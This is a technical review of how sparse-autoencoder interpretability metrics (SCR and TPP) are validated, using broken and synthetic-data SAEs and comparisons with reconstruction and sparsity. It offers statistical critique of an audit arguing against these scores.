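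SCR passes easily. Its score falls by 0.21, and with three runs of each SAE, a fall of about 0.07 would have been enough to rule out noise. TPP's score falls by 0.042 for the shuffled SAE and 0.044 for the random one, but by the same calculation each fall would have to be nearly 0.05. Chanin is therefore too generous in saying that TPP also drops well outside its noise. TPP probably does detect both broken SAEs, since both scores are close to zero, but N = 50 or 100 would have made a better test.

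The three scores at the bottom of the table (sparse probing, SAE Probes and automated interpretability) can't detect a shuffled decoder. They depend only on when latents fire, which shuffling doesn't change. An SAE whose latents fire on the right texts but write meaningless directions would get the same scores as the original, even though it is useless for removing a concept.

RAVEL detects the shuffling, but its result is less informative because it feeds the language model the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, and shuffling ruins the reconstruction. SCR adds the error term back, so its score falling to zero shows that the directions of the ablated latents matter.

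The random SAE also partly addresses the concern that dense SAEs gain TPP by chance. At an L0 of about 125 and N = 10, its TPP score was close to zero. The test doesn't cover an L0 above 400, where TPP scores are highest.

### SAEs for an untrained language model

Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained 16k TopK SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, and others on the same layer of a copy with its initial random weights, for 100 million tokens each. A random model has learned no concepts, so its SAEs should do worse. They did much worse on SCR and sparse probing and slightly worse on automated interpretability, but better on TPP.

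The researchers defend TPP by arguing that probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. For sparse probing, a probe on the full activation vector reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

If the TPP probes had these same accuracies, the highest scores possible in practice would be 0.44 for the trained model and 0.34 for the random one. Dividing each score by its maximum would therefore widen the random model's lead, so the defence works only if a small ablation also changes a weak probe's answers more easily than a strong probe's.

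The 84% also suggests that a random model still carries information about the text. Its layers pass along which words the text contains, and words alone can reveal a profession or a product category. An SAE trained on these activations could learn latents for single words, and ablating those latents would damage one class's probe more than the others. If so, TPP correctly detects separate latents, but the latents only represent words. Running TPP on a random-weight SAE for each model would help, because the experimenter could then subtract the accuracy that the weaker probes lose under any ablation.

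### Scores during training

A score that measures SAE quality should rise as the SAE trains. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used this as a sanity check when they proposed SCR and TPP, and both scores passed. They trained six TopK and six ReLU SAEs for 200 million tokens. The SAEs improved on average throughout training, but reached 85% of their final SCR score within the first 20 million tokens. The SAEBench paper found slow improvement on many measures up to 500 million tokens.

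Chanin followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each with 32k latents, for 1.5 billion tokens. He fitted a straight line to each score after the first 100 million. These are the slopes for TPP, in points of score per billion tokens:

| SAE | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, $k = 50$ | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 100$ | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
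| Matryoshka, $k = 50$ | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, $k = 100$ | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.029 | −0.046 |

TPP fell for all four SAEs at N = 50 and above, but it rose for all four at N = 10. Chanin writes in the introduction that TPP gets worse the more an SAE trains, but this holds only for the larger values of N.

At N = 10, the SCR scores of both BatchTopK SAEs fell, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, while those of the Matryoshka SAEs did not. At N = 50 and above, the scores of all four SAEs fell. The BatchTopK declines are unlikely to be random. Chanin measured a standard deviation of about 0.008 by reseeding another SAE. If scores vary independently by that much across his 24 or so checkpoints, the slope has a standard error of only about 0.004. But he trained each SAE once, so the trend might differ in another training run.

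Most of the conflict with the earlier papers comes from which part of training they covered. The 2024 paper evaluated checkpoints at 0%, 1%, 10%, 31% and 100% of training, and only the last, at 200 million tokens, falls in the range where Chanin measured his slopes. SAEBench has two checkpoints in that range, at 150 and 500 million tokens. A loss of 0.065 per billion tokens would lower SCR by 0.023 between them, which is less than the 0.031 difference needed to tell two single runs apart. An SAE whose score rises quickly for 50 million tokens and then declines slowly would produce all three results.

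Token ranges don't fully explain the disagreement, because Chanin's other Matryoshka SAEs trained for only 300 million tokens and their SCR and TPP scores also declined at large N. The ablation budget probably accounts for the rest, since the earlier papers based their main results on 20 latents or at most 50.

A score that falls during training may still be accurate. Chanin argues that the decline at N = 500 would imply that an untrained SAE beats a trained one, but his slopes leave out the untrained starting point and the first 100 million tokens, so they show only that a partly trained SAE can outscore a fully trained one. That ranking could be correct if longer training increases feature absorption, because an SAE might then reconstruct better while its concepts become harder to remove. The SCR results at N = 10 fit this explanation, since scores fell for BatchTopK but held up for Matryoshka,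 which is designed to resist absorption.

Absorption explains the TPP results less well, because it should lower scores most at small budgets, where TPP rose. Perhaps latents become more specific during training, so the top ten capture more of a class and the next several hundred contain less information relevant to it. Chanin didn't test either explanation.

Either way, SAEs trained on different numbers of tokens are hard to compare. At the faster of the two BatchTopK rates, an extra billion tokens would lower an SAE's SCR score by 0.065, twice the difference needed to tell two single runs apart.

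### Artificial data with planted concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, so nobody can say how much of it an SAE has found. *SynthSAEBench* gets around this with artificial activation vectors. Its standard dataset has 16,384 planted features, each a fixed random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A sample is the sum of the features that happen to be active:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

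Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero when the feature is off) and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. On average 34 features are active at once. The dataset reproduces some of the structure that makes real concepts hard to separate. Features are correlated, a few are common and most are rare, and 10,880 of them form 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, as "pig" implies "mammal", and siblings are never active together.

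Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five architectures at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. The architectures were ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because real SAEs are probably also too narrow to represent everything in a model.

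To grade them he used GT-MCC, the ground-truth mean correlation coefficient. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity between paired directions is as high as possible, then averages:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(j,i)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{u}_i|$$

The directions have length 1, so each term is a cosine similarity. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with two features, and latent B has similarities of 0.7 and 0.1 with the same two features. Pairing each latent with a different feature gives either $0.9 + 0.1$ or $0.8 + 0.7$. GT-MCC uses the pairing with the larger sum, so it is $1.5 / 2 = 0.75$. A perfect SAE scores 1. The trained SAEs scored between 0.56 and 0.79.

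GT-MCC compares directions only. A second measure, GT-F1, checks whether latents fire on the right samples, penalising both missed and false activations.

Chanin then rebuilt SCR and TPP on the artificial data. For SCR, he paired an intended feature with a spurious one from a different tree, or combined two features with "or" to make a broader concept. He trained the biased probe on samples where both were on or both off, and used 9 to 12 pairs for each of three random seeds. For TPP, the classes were groups of four sibling features. Half of the 60 groups came from the 4,096 most common features, which the SAEs had room to learn. The other half came from rarer features and served as a control, because an SAE's quality should hardly affect its score on features it does not represent.

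The table gives rank correlations across the 35 SAEs. A value of +1 means the score puts the SAEs in the same order as the ground truth, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

| Score and ground truth | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR with GT-MCC | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR with GT-F1 | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| TPP with GT-MCC, common features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
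| TPP with GT-F1, common features | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| TPP with GT-MCC, rare features | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

At N = 10, SCR ranks the SAEs moderately well, with a correlation of +0.65 between score and quality. With 35 SAEs, the 95% range is about 0.4 to 0.8, though it should be somewhat wider because the SAEs come from only five families. The correlation falls to −0.31 at N = 50, and at N = 500 better SAEs clearly tend to score lower.

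The reversal probably starts at a smaller N here than it would on a real model. A planted concept is only one or two features, so a good SAE can represent it with a couple of latents, and ablating more can only do harm. Ablating 500 latents also removes 12% of the latents in these SAEs, but less than 1% in a 65k SAE. On real activations, the 16k Gemma Scope SAE kept improving up to N = 50. The result is a good reason to distrust SCR at very large N, but it doesn't show that the limit is 50 for a real SAE.

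TPP at N = 10 has no relation to GT-MCC. The correlation is stronger at larger budgets, but it is stronger still on the rare features, where it should have been near zero. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes features it represents with features it doesn't. TPP's negative correlation with GT-F1 may have a simpler cause, since GT-F1 falls as L0 rises in four of the five architectures, while TPP on real models tends to rise with L0.

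### A perfect SAE with a middling score

Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents match the 4,096 most common features exactly. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at N = 10.

One possible cause is zero-ablation itself. Suppose the spurious feature adds 1.2 to the biased probe's output and the intended feature adds 1.0. In training the two always coincide, so the output is either 2.2 or 0, and the probe learns to answer "yes" above 1.1. These are its outputs on the balanced test set, with wrong answers in bold:

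| Features present | Before ablation | Half of spurious signal removed | All removed | Replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.2 | 1.6 | **1.0** | 1.6 |
| Intended only | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** | 1.6 |
| Spurious only | **1.2** | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% | 100% |

If the oracle is always right, an SAE that removes half of the spurious signal scores 0.5, while a perfect SAE scores 0. The perfect SAE fails because removing the whole signal pushes every sample towards "no", but the frozen probe keeps its threshold of 1.1. Setting the latent to its average activation instead of zero would remove the same information without the shift, and the perfect SAE would score 1.

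This problem should be milder on the biographies, where one latent may fire on "she" and another on "he". Ablating both removes a push in each direction, so the outputs stay closer to the threshold. It could still affect a pair in which most of the evidence is on one side. Anyone reimplementing SCR can check by setting the ablated latents to their average values as well as to zero.

### Batch size and other versions of the artificial data

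SCR's correlation with GT-MCC also depends on the settings of the probe. Chanin varied the batch size in probe training at N = 10, using the 35 trained SAEs, three broken ones and the perfect one:

| Probe batch size | Correlation with GT-MCC |
|---|---|
| 8 | +0.72 |
| 16 (default) | +0.79 |
| 32 | +0.70 |
| 64 | +0.54 |

The default batch size of 16 does best, but the sweep used only one random seed for the tasks. Over three seeds, the same 39 SAEs at that batch size gave an average of +0.64, so the other two seeds must have averaged about +0.57. Changing the tasks therefore matters about as much as raising the batch size to 64. The sweep is better evidence than that comparison suggests, because it used the same tasks for all four batch sizes, but it isn't enough to show that 16 is better than 8 or 32.

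Chanin's strongest criticism of SCR at N = 10 comes from three variants of the dataset. For each he trained five new SAEs with different L0 values and used one task seed. The table compares SCR with sparse probing for single features, counting only trained SAEs:

| Dataset | SCR, N = 10 | Sparse probing, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (35 SAEs) | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| Activation strengths vary more | +0.90 | +0.90 |
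| Features active half as often | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features active 1.5 times as often | −0.10 | +1.00 |

He concludes that random variation in the tasks can't account for a swing from +0.90 to −0.10. But five SAEs are very few for a rank correlation. A standard approximation converts each correlation $\rho$ to $\operatorname{artanh}\rho$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ SAEs. The gap between the two variants is then

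$$\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.90) - \operatorname{artanh}(-0.10)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}}} \approx 1.6$$

standard errors. The approximation is crude for such small samples, but 1.6 would not count as a reliable difference even if Chanin had chosen the two variants in advance, and they are the highest and lowest of three.

He also treats the two tests unequally. Sparse probing has no correlation on one variant, which he attributes to GT-MCC not changing steadily with L0 there. He may well be right, but the same kind of explanation could apply to SCR's −0.10, which he presents as a failure of the score.

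### Should researchers avoid both scores?

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench and the first author of *SynthSAEBench*, advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. He recommends reporting reconstruction measures, sparse probing, SAE Probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score instead.

His case against TPP is strong. At N = 10, the score is mostly noise and is unrelated to GT-MCC. At N = 50 and 100, it separates very different SAEs and correlates moderately with GT-MCC. But it also falls during training and correlates more with the control features than with the features it is meant to test.

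The evidence against SCR is strong at large budgets but much weaker at N = 10. At N = 10, SCR detects both kinds of broken SAE, separates very different SAEs, and correlates with GT-MCC slightly better than sparse probing of single features did with 16 latents. That sparse-probing test also could barely separate good SAEs, because almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on it. The main evidence against SCR at N = 10 is the perfect SAE's rank, the BatchTopK SAEs' decline in training, and SCR's inability to separate close variants of one architecture.

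It is uncertain how far the artificial results carry over to real models. *SynthSAEBench* presents its dataset as a minimum test for SAEs, since an architecture that can't recover features from data built to suit it is unlikely to do so on a real model. This argument is less convincing for a benchmark score, because a real profession may not be a single direction, and a biography is a sequence of many tokens, whereas an artificial sample is one vector. The evidence that the dataset is realistic is also partly circular. Some of it is that Matryoshka SAEs do well on both the dataset and SAEBench, which is evidence of realism only if SAEBench's scores have some validity.

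Apart from RAVEL and the reconstruction measures, the recommended replacements can't detect a shuffled decoder, so they can't test whether ablating latents removes a concept. RAVEL is the closest substitute, but SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against planted features because it needs a real language model.

A more moderate policy fits the evidence better. Researchers can keep SCR at N = 10 or 20 as one measure among several, use it to identify large differences between SAEs trained on the same number of tokens, and report scores for a shuffled and a random SAE alongside. Karvonen and colleagues similarly wrote in 2024 that SCR and TPP should serve only as additional evidence within a broader set of tests.

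ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, lists Chanin's audit among its papers. Researchers still use both scores. In August 2026, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili used SCR and TPP to study pruning in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. Pruning sets some of a language model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. They kept each SAE fixed and measured how its scores changed when they pruned the model. They chose N = 10 because it lay in a stable range and separated the pruning methods most clearly.

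For TPP, that is the budget at which Chanin found no correlation with GT-MCC. Choosing N for the clearest separation also risks exaggerating the differences between pruning methods. A larger problem is that pruning changes the language model, while Karvonen and colleagues built the scores to compare SAEs on one model. A pruned model produces different activations, and a biased probe trained on them may rely more on gender and less on profession. SCR could then change even if the SAE separated the two concepts as well as before. Gupte and colleagues evaluated every layer of Gemma-2-2B and repeated the study on three other models, so a consistent pattern is less likely to be due to chance, but this problem remains. Publishing the biased probe's accuracy on each label before and after pruning would show how much of the change in SCR comes from the probe.

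## Why the scores disagree with reconstruction and sparsity

SCR sometimes disagrees with reconstruction and L0, the metrics most SAE papers report first. This may be because an SAE can reconstruct well without separating concepts, or because SCR can give a low score to an SAE that does separate them.

### How large the disagreement is

For 65k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues rank the architectures on loss recovered, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka is fifth on loss recovered but first on SCR, while ReLU is last on both.

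The five architectures between Matryoshka and ReLU are hard to tell apart on SCR. If they are treated as tied, these positions give a rough rank correlation of +0.27 between loss recovered and SCR. Depending on how the ties are broken, the correlation ranges from −0.21 to +0.64. Leaving out Matryoshka raises the value with ties from +0.27 to +0.65, so most of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from that one architecture. TPP also gives +0.27, because Matryoshka is again first and ReLU last. With only seven architectures, none of these values differs reliably from zero.

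On Pythia-160M the reconstruction trends are similar, but Matryoshka's lead on SCR disappears, so this conflict may be specific to the larger model.

Architecture is only one of the things that can differ between two SAEs, and the others produce different patterns:

| Change to the SAE | Reconstruction | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK to Matryoshka | Slightly worse | Better | Better |
| More latents, no nested loss | Better | Mostly worse at N = 20 | Worse |
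| Higher L0 | Better | Best at moderate L0 | Better |
| Training beyond 100 million tokens | Better | Worse at N = 50 and above | Worse at N = 50 and above |

A correlation across a suite of SAEs therefore depends on how those SAEs differ. As reconstruction improves, TPP will seem to improve if the SAEs differ mainly in L0, and to worsen if they differ mainly in width. SAEBench publishes results for individual SAEs, so readers can calculate the correlation separately at each width and L0, which is much easier to interpret.

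Chanin measured agreement between scores more generally by ranking four SAEs on each score and correlating the rankings for every pair of scores. He left out scores whose signal-to-noise ratio was below 1. The average correlation was +0.44 over 30 scores for a set of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, and +0.08 over 17 scores for a set of four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE.

Both averages include pairs of metrics that are bound to agree. Explained variance is a rescaled MSE, so the two always rank SAEs the same way, and SCR at N = 20 ablates every latent that SCR at N = 10 does. The agreement between SCR and reconstruction could therefore be well below +0.44.

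Chanin's text directly compares SCR with reconstruction once. Among the Matryoshka variants, SCR at N = 100 had a correlation between −0.2 and −0.4 with MSE, which he reversed so that higher meant better. Two random rankings of four SAEs have a correlation of −0.2 or lower 46% of the time, so this result is not evidence that SCR and reconstruction are opposed.

For each of the three training seeds, the variant with the best reconstruction also had the best TPP score at N = 500. A random score would match reconstruction this way once in 64 tries. But Chanin evaluated SCR and TPP at seven budgets each, and at least one of 14 independent random scores would match about 20% of the time.

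### Absorption lowers L0 and leaves reconstruction unchanged

An SAE's training loss does not depend directly on which latent holds which concept. Suppose a general concept, such as "US city", is present in 20% of inputs, and a specific one that implies it, such as "New York", in 5%. The SAE can give each concept its own latent, or it can let the "New York" latent absorb the general concept:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
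|---|---|---|
| "US city" latent fires on | 20% of inputs | 15% of inputs |
| "New York" latent fires on | 5% of inputs | 5% of inputs |
| Active latents per input | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| US-city inputs missed by ablating the "US city" latent | None | A quarter |

The absorbed version does better on reconstruction and L0 but worse on ablation. If SCR measured the share of inputs from which ablating one latent removed the concept, separate latents would score 1 and absorbed ones 0.75. Ablating the "New York" latent as well would remove the concept from the remaining quarter, but it would also remove everything else the SAE encodes about New York.

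At matched L0, absorption can even improve reconstruction. An SAE with 100 such pairs would need five fewer active latents per input, and a TopK SAE with $k = 80$ could use those five to represent something else.

The ReLU SAE's penalty on the sum of activations creates the same incentive, though a weaker one. If both concepts have strength 1 and lie at right angles, a single latent of unit length needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to carry both, while separate latents need 1 each. The average sum falls from 0.25 to

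$$0.15 + 0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.22$$

An SAE can have perfect sparsity and reconstruction and still be useless for removing concepts. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could hold one latent for every possible activation vector and reconstruct them all exactly. Ablating 20 of its latents would affect only texts that produce those 20 exact vectors, so its SCR score would be close to zero.

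The reconstruction term can also reward mixing directly, as in feature hedging. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, a stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent hedging when one concept implied the other, because the mixed latent fired no more often than the clean one. A stronger penalty did help when the concepts were only positively correlated, with the latent mixed at 0.001 and clean at 0.1.

Results on real SAEs partly support this account. Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption in SAEBench despite middling reconstruction. P-annealing SAEs consistently do better than gated SAEs on absorption and worse on loss recovered. But ReLU SAEs are worst on both, so a poor training method can worsen both measures instead of trading reconstruction for less absorption.

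### Better reconstruction without better latents

Artificial data provides a cleaner test because the experimenter knows which features were planted. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered those features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best but reconstructed poorly. Variation between seeds can't explain this reversal, because each architecture was trained with five seeds at every L0, and for most of them the spread was too small to see on the charts. A fault in SCR can't explain it either, because these tests didn't use SCR.

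Matching Pursuit's step-by-step encoding suggests how this happens. If $c_t$ is the cosine similarity between the latent chosen at step $t$ and the part of the activation still unexplained at that step, the squared error after $k$ steps is

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{x}\|^2\prod_{t=1}^{k}(1 - c_t^2)$$

This formula holds whether or not the chosen directions are real features. If every match had a cosine similarity of only 0.2, 25 steps would still remove 64% of the activation's squared length. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents in one pass, so it can't choose later latents to fit what earlier ones left over.

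Such partial matches are easier to find when feature directions overlap more. The experiments varied the overlap by placing the same features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. In the standard 768 dimensions, a feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. This similarity is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension, so it should be roughly 0.26 at 256 dimensions and 0.11 at 1,536. As overlap grew, Matching Pursuit reconstructed better but recovered the features less well, while the other architectures reconstructed worse.

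Matching Pursuit is an extreme case, and SAEBench's seven architectures do not include it. But the artificial experiments also reproduced the more familiar pattern. With a deeper hierarchy of features, Matryoshka again recovered features best despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were in between on both measures, and the ReLU SAE was poor on both.

The probing study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* provides evidence from real models. In a post about it, its first authors, Subhash and Josh, report that newer architectures reconstruct better at a given sparsity but don't produce reliably better probes, with any gain marginal at best and not statistically significant. The study used 113 classification datasets, some deliberately difficult. In one, the probe must predict whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether the second half of a text follows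 logically from the first. The researchers also tested probes with very few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

This study is broad enough that its result is unlikely to be an accident of a few concepts. But it is indirect evidence about SCR, because split and absorbed concepts can hurt a probe less than they hurt ablation. A non-significant gain may also be real but small. And probing and reconstruction do agree when training time varies, since both improved steadily in Chanin's four long training runs.

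Subhash and Josh would like to see SAEs trained with losses that reward interpretable latents or performance on practical tasks, even if reconstruction at a given sparsity gets slightly worse. The nested loss is already a step in this direction.

### Most of the SAE could vanish without changing its SCR score

Because SCR and TPP add the reconstruction error back, a poor reconstruction has little effect on an SAE's score. If a 65k JumpReLU SAE kept only the 20 top-ranked latents for each of SCR's eight class pairs, it would have at most 160 latents, or 0.24% of the original number. Its reconstruction would be terrible, but its SCR score at N = 20 would be exactly the same, because the experimenter would ablate the same latents and the error term would restore everything the deleted ones represented.

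SCR therefore doesn't measure how well the SAE represents anything but the tested concepts. This explains how SCR and reconstruction can disagree, but probably not why Matryoshka leads on SCR and trails on reconstruction, because in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison it also scores best on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which leaves out the error term.

### A few concepts against every token

Reconstruction error averages over everything the SAE represents in all the evaluation text, while SCR averages over only eight class pairs and TPP over ten classes. An SAE that happens to split "nurse" badly but handles most other concepts well will score lower on SCR, but its reconstruction error will barely change. Reseeding doesn't reveal this kind of luck, because every run uses the same class pairs.

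Chanin's results for two probing tests suggest how much a wider range of concepts could help. SAEBench's original sparse probing uses five datasets, while SAE Probes uses 113:

| With one latent | Sparse probing | SAE Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over five evaluation seeds | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Average agreement between training seeds on how to rank the four Matryoshka variants | −0.33 | +0.67 |

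SAE Probes also tunes each probe's penalty by cross-validation, so the extra datasets may not deserve all the credit.

SAE Probes gave more consistent results but still disagreed with reconstruction. For all three training seeds, the Matryoshka variant with two randomly drawn prefixes per training step scored best on SAE Probes with five latents, while the variant with a single prefix had the best MSE. Picking one of the four variants at random for each seed would give the same variant all three times 6% of the time, so this evidence is only suggestive. It fits the probing study, where probing performance did not follow reconstruction even across 113 datasets. Adding class pairs to SCR would probably make it more reliable without making it agree with MSE.

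### How far noise can lower a correlation

Even if SCR and reconstruction ranked SAEs identically in truth, noise in either one would hide some of the agreement. Let a score's reliability $R$ be the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the SAEs. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the expected correlation is approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_{\text{SCR}}\,R_{\text{MSE}}}$$

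Statisticians call this attenuation. Consider SCR at N = 10 on the four close Matryoshka variants. Averaging each training run removes most of the variation between checkpoints. That leaves the 9% of the variance that comes from the variants and the 45% that comes from training seeds, so

$$R_{\text{SCR}} \approx \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.45} \approx 0.17$$

Training seeds account for almost none of the variance in MSE, so the reliability of MSE is close to 1. If the true correlation were perfect, the measured correlation would then be about $\sqrt{0.17 \times 1} \approx 0.41$.

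That limit is too high, because seed noise also inflates the variants' 9% share. Rankings of the variants by SCR at N = 10 had an average correlation of −0.20 between training seeds, compared with +1.00 for rankings by MSE. If the SCR ranking isn't reproducible across seeds, it can't consistently agree with the ranking from any other metric. Noise alone is therefore enough to explain the low agreement between SCR and reconstruction on close variants.

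Noise is a poor explanation for SAEs that differ a lot. On Chanin's panel of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the signal-to-noise ratio was at least 3.5 for SCR at N = 10 and 14.2 for MSE. A ratio $s$ corresponds to a reliability of $s^2/(s^2+1)$, so noise would lower a perfect correlation between the two only to about 0.96. For TPP at N = 10, where the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.6, noise would lower it to between 0.74 and 0.85. These correlations would be somewhat lower if they accounted for variation between training seeds.

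Attenuation also only shrinks a correlation towards zero, so it can't turn real agreement between the metrics into a consistent reversal, such as the fall in SCR at small budgets as Gemma Scope SAEs get wider and reconstruct better.

### When the removal score is at fault

Some disagreements are reasons to doubt SCR and TPP. SCR at N = 500 and TPP at N = 10 both failed the tests on artificial data, so neither score should take precedence over reconstruction at those budgets.

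TPP and reconstruction both improve as L0 rises, but this agreement can be misleading because part of the rise in TPP may come from density alone.

Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements, because "SAE quality" covers several properties. On the artificial data, latent directions tend to match feature directions as well or better as L0 rises, but in most architectures the latents fire less accurately, so no single ranking could reflect both properties.

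When Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs are compared, the artificial data supports the SCR ranking at small budgets over the reconstruction ranking, because Matryoshka recovers the planted features better on both properties. The effect of training time is harder to judge. SCR fell as the BatchTopK SAEs trained, which could reflect growing absorption or a defect in the score, and Chanin's artificial-data results don't settle this because they compare finished SAEs. Measuring SCR and feature recovery at successive checkpoints of one artificial-data run would help distinguish the two explanations, and would take only 20 to 30 minutes per SAE.
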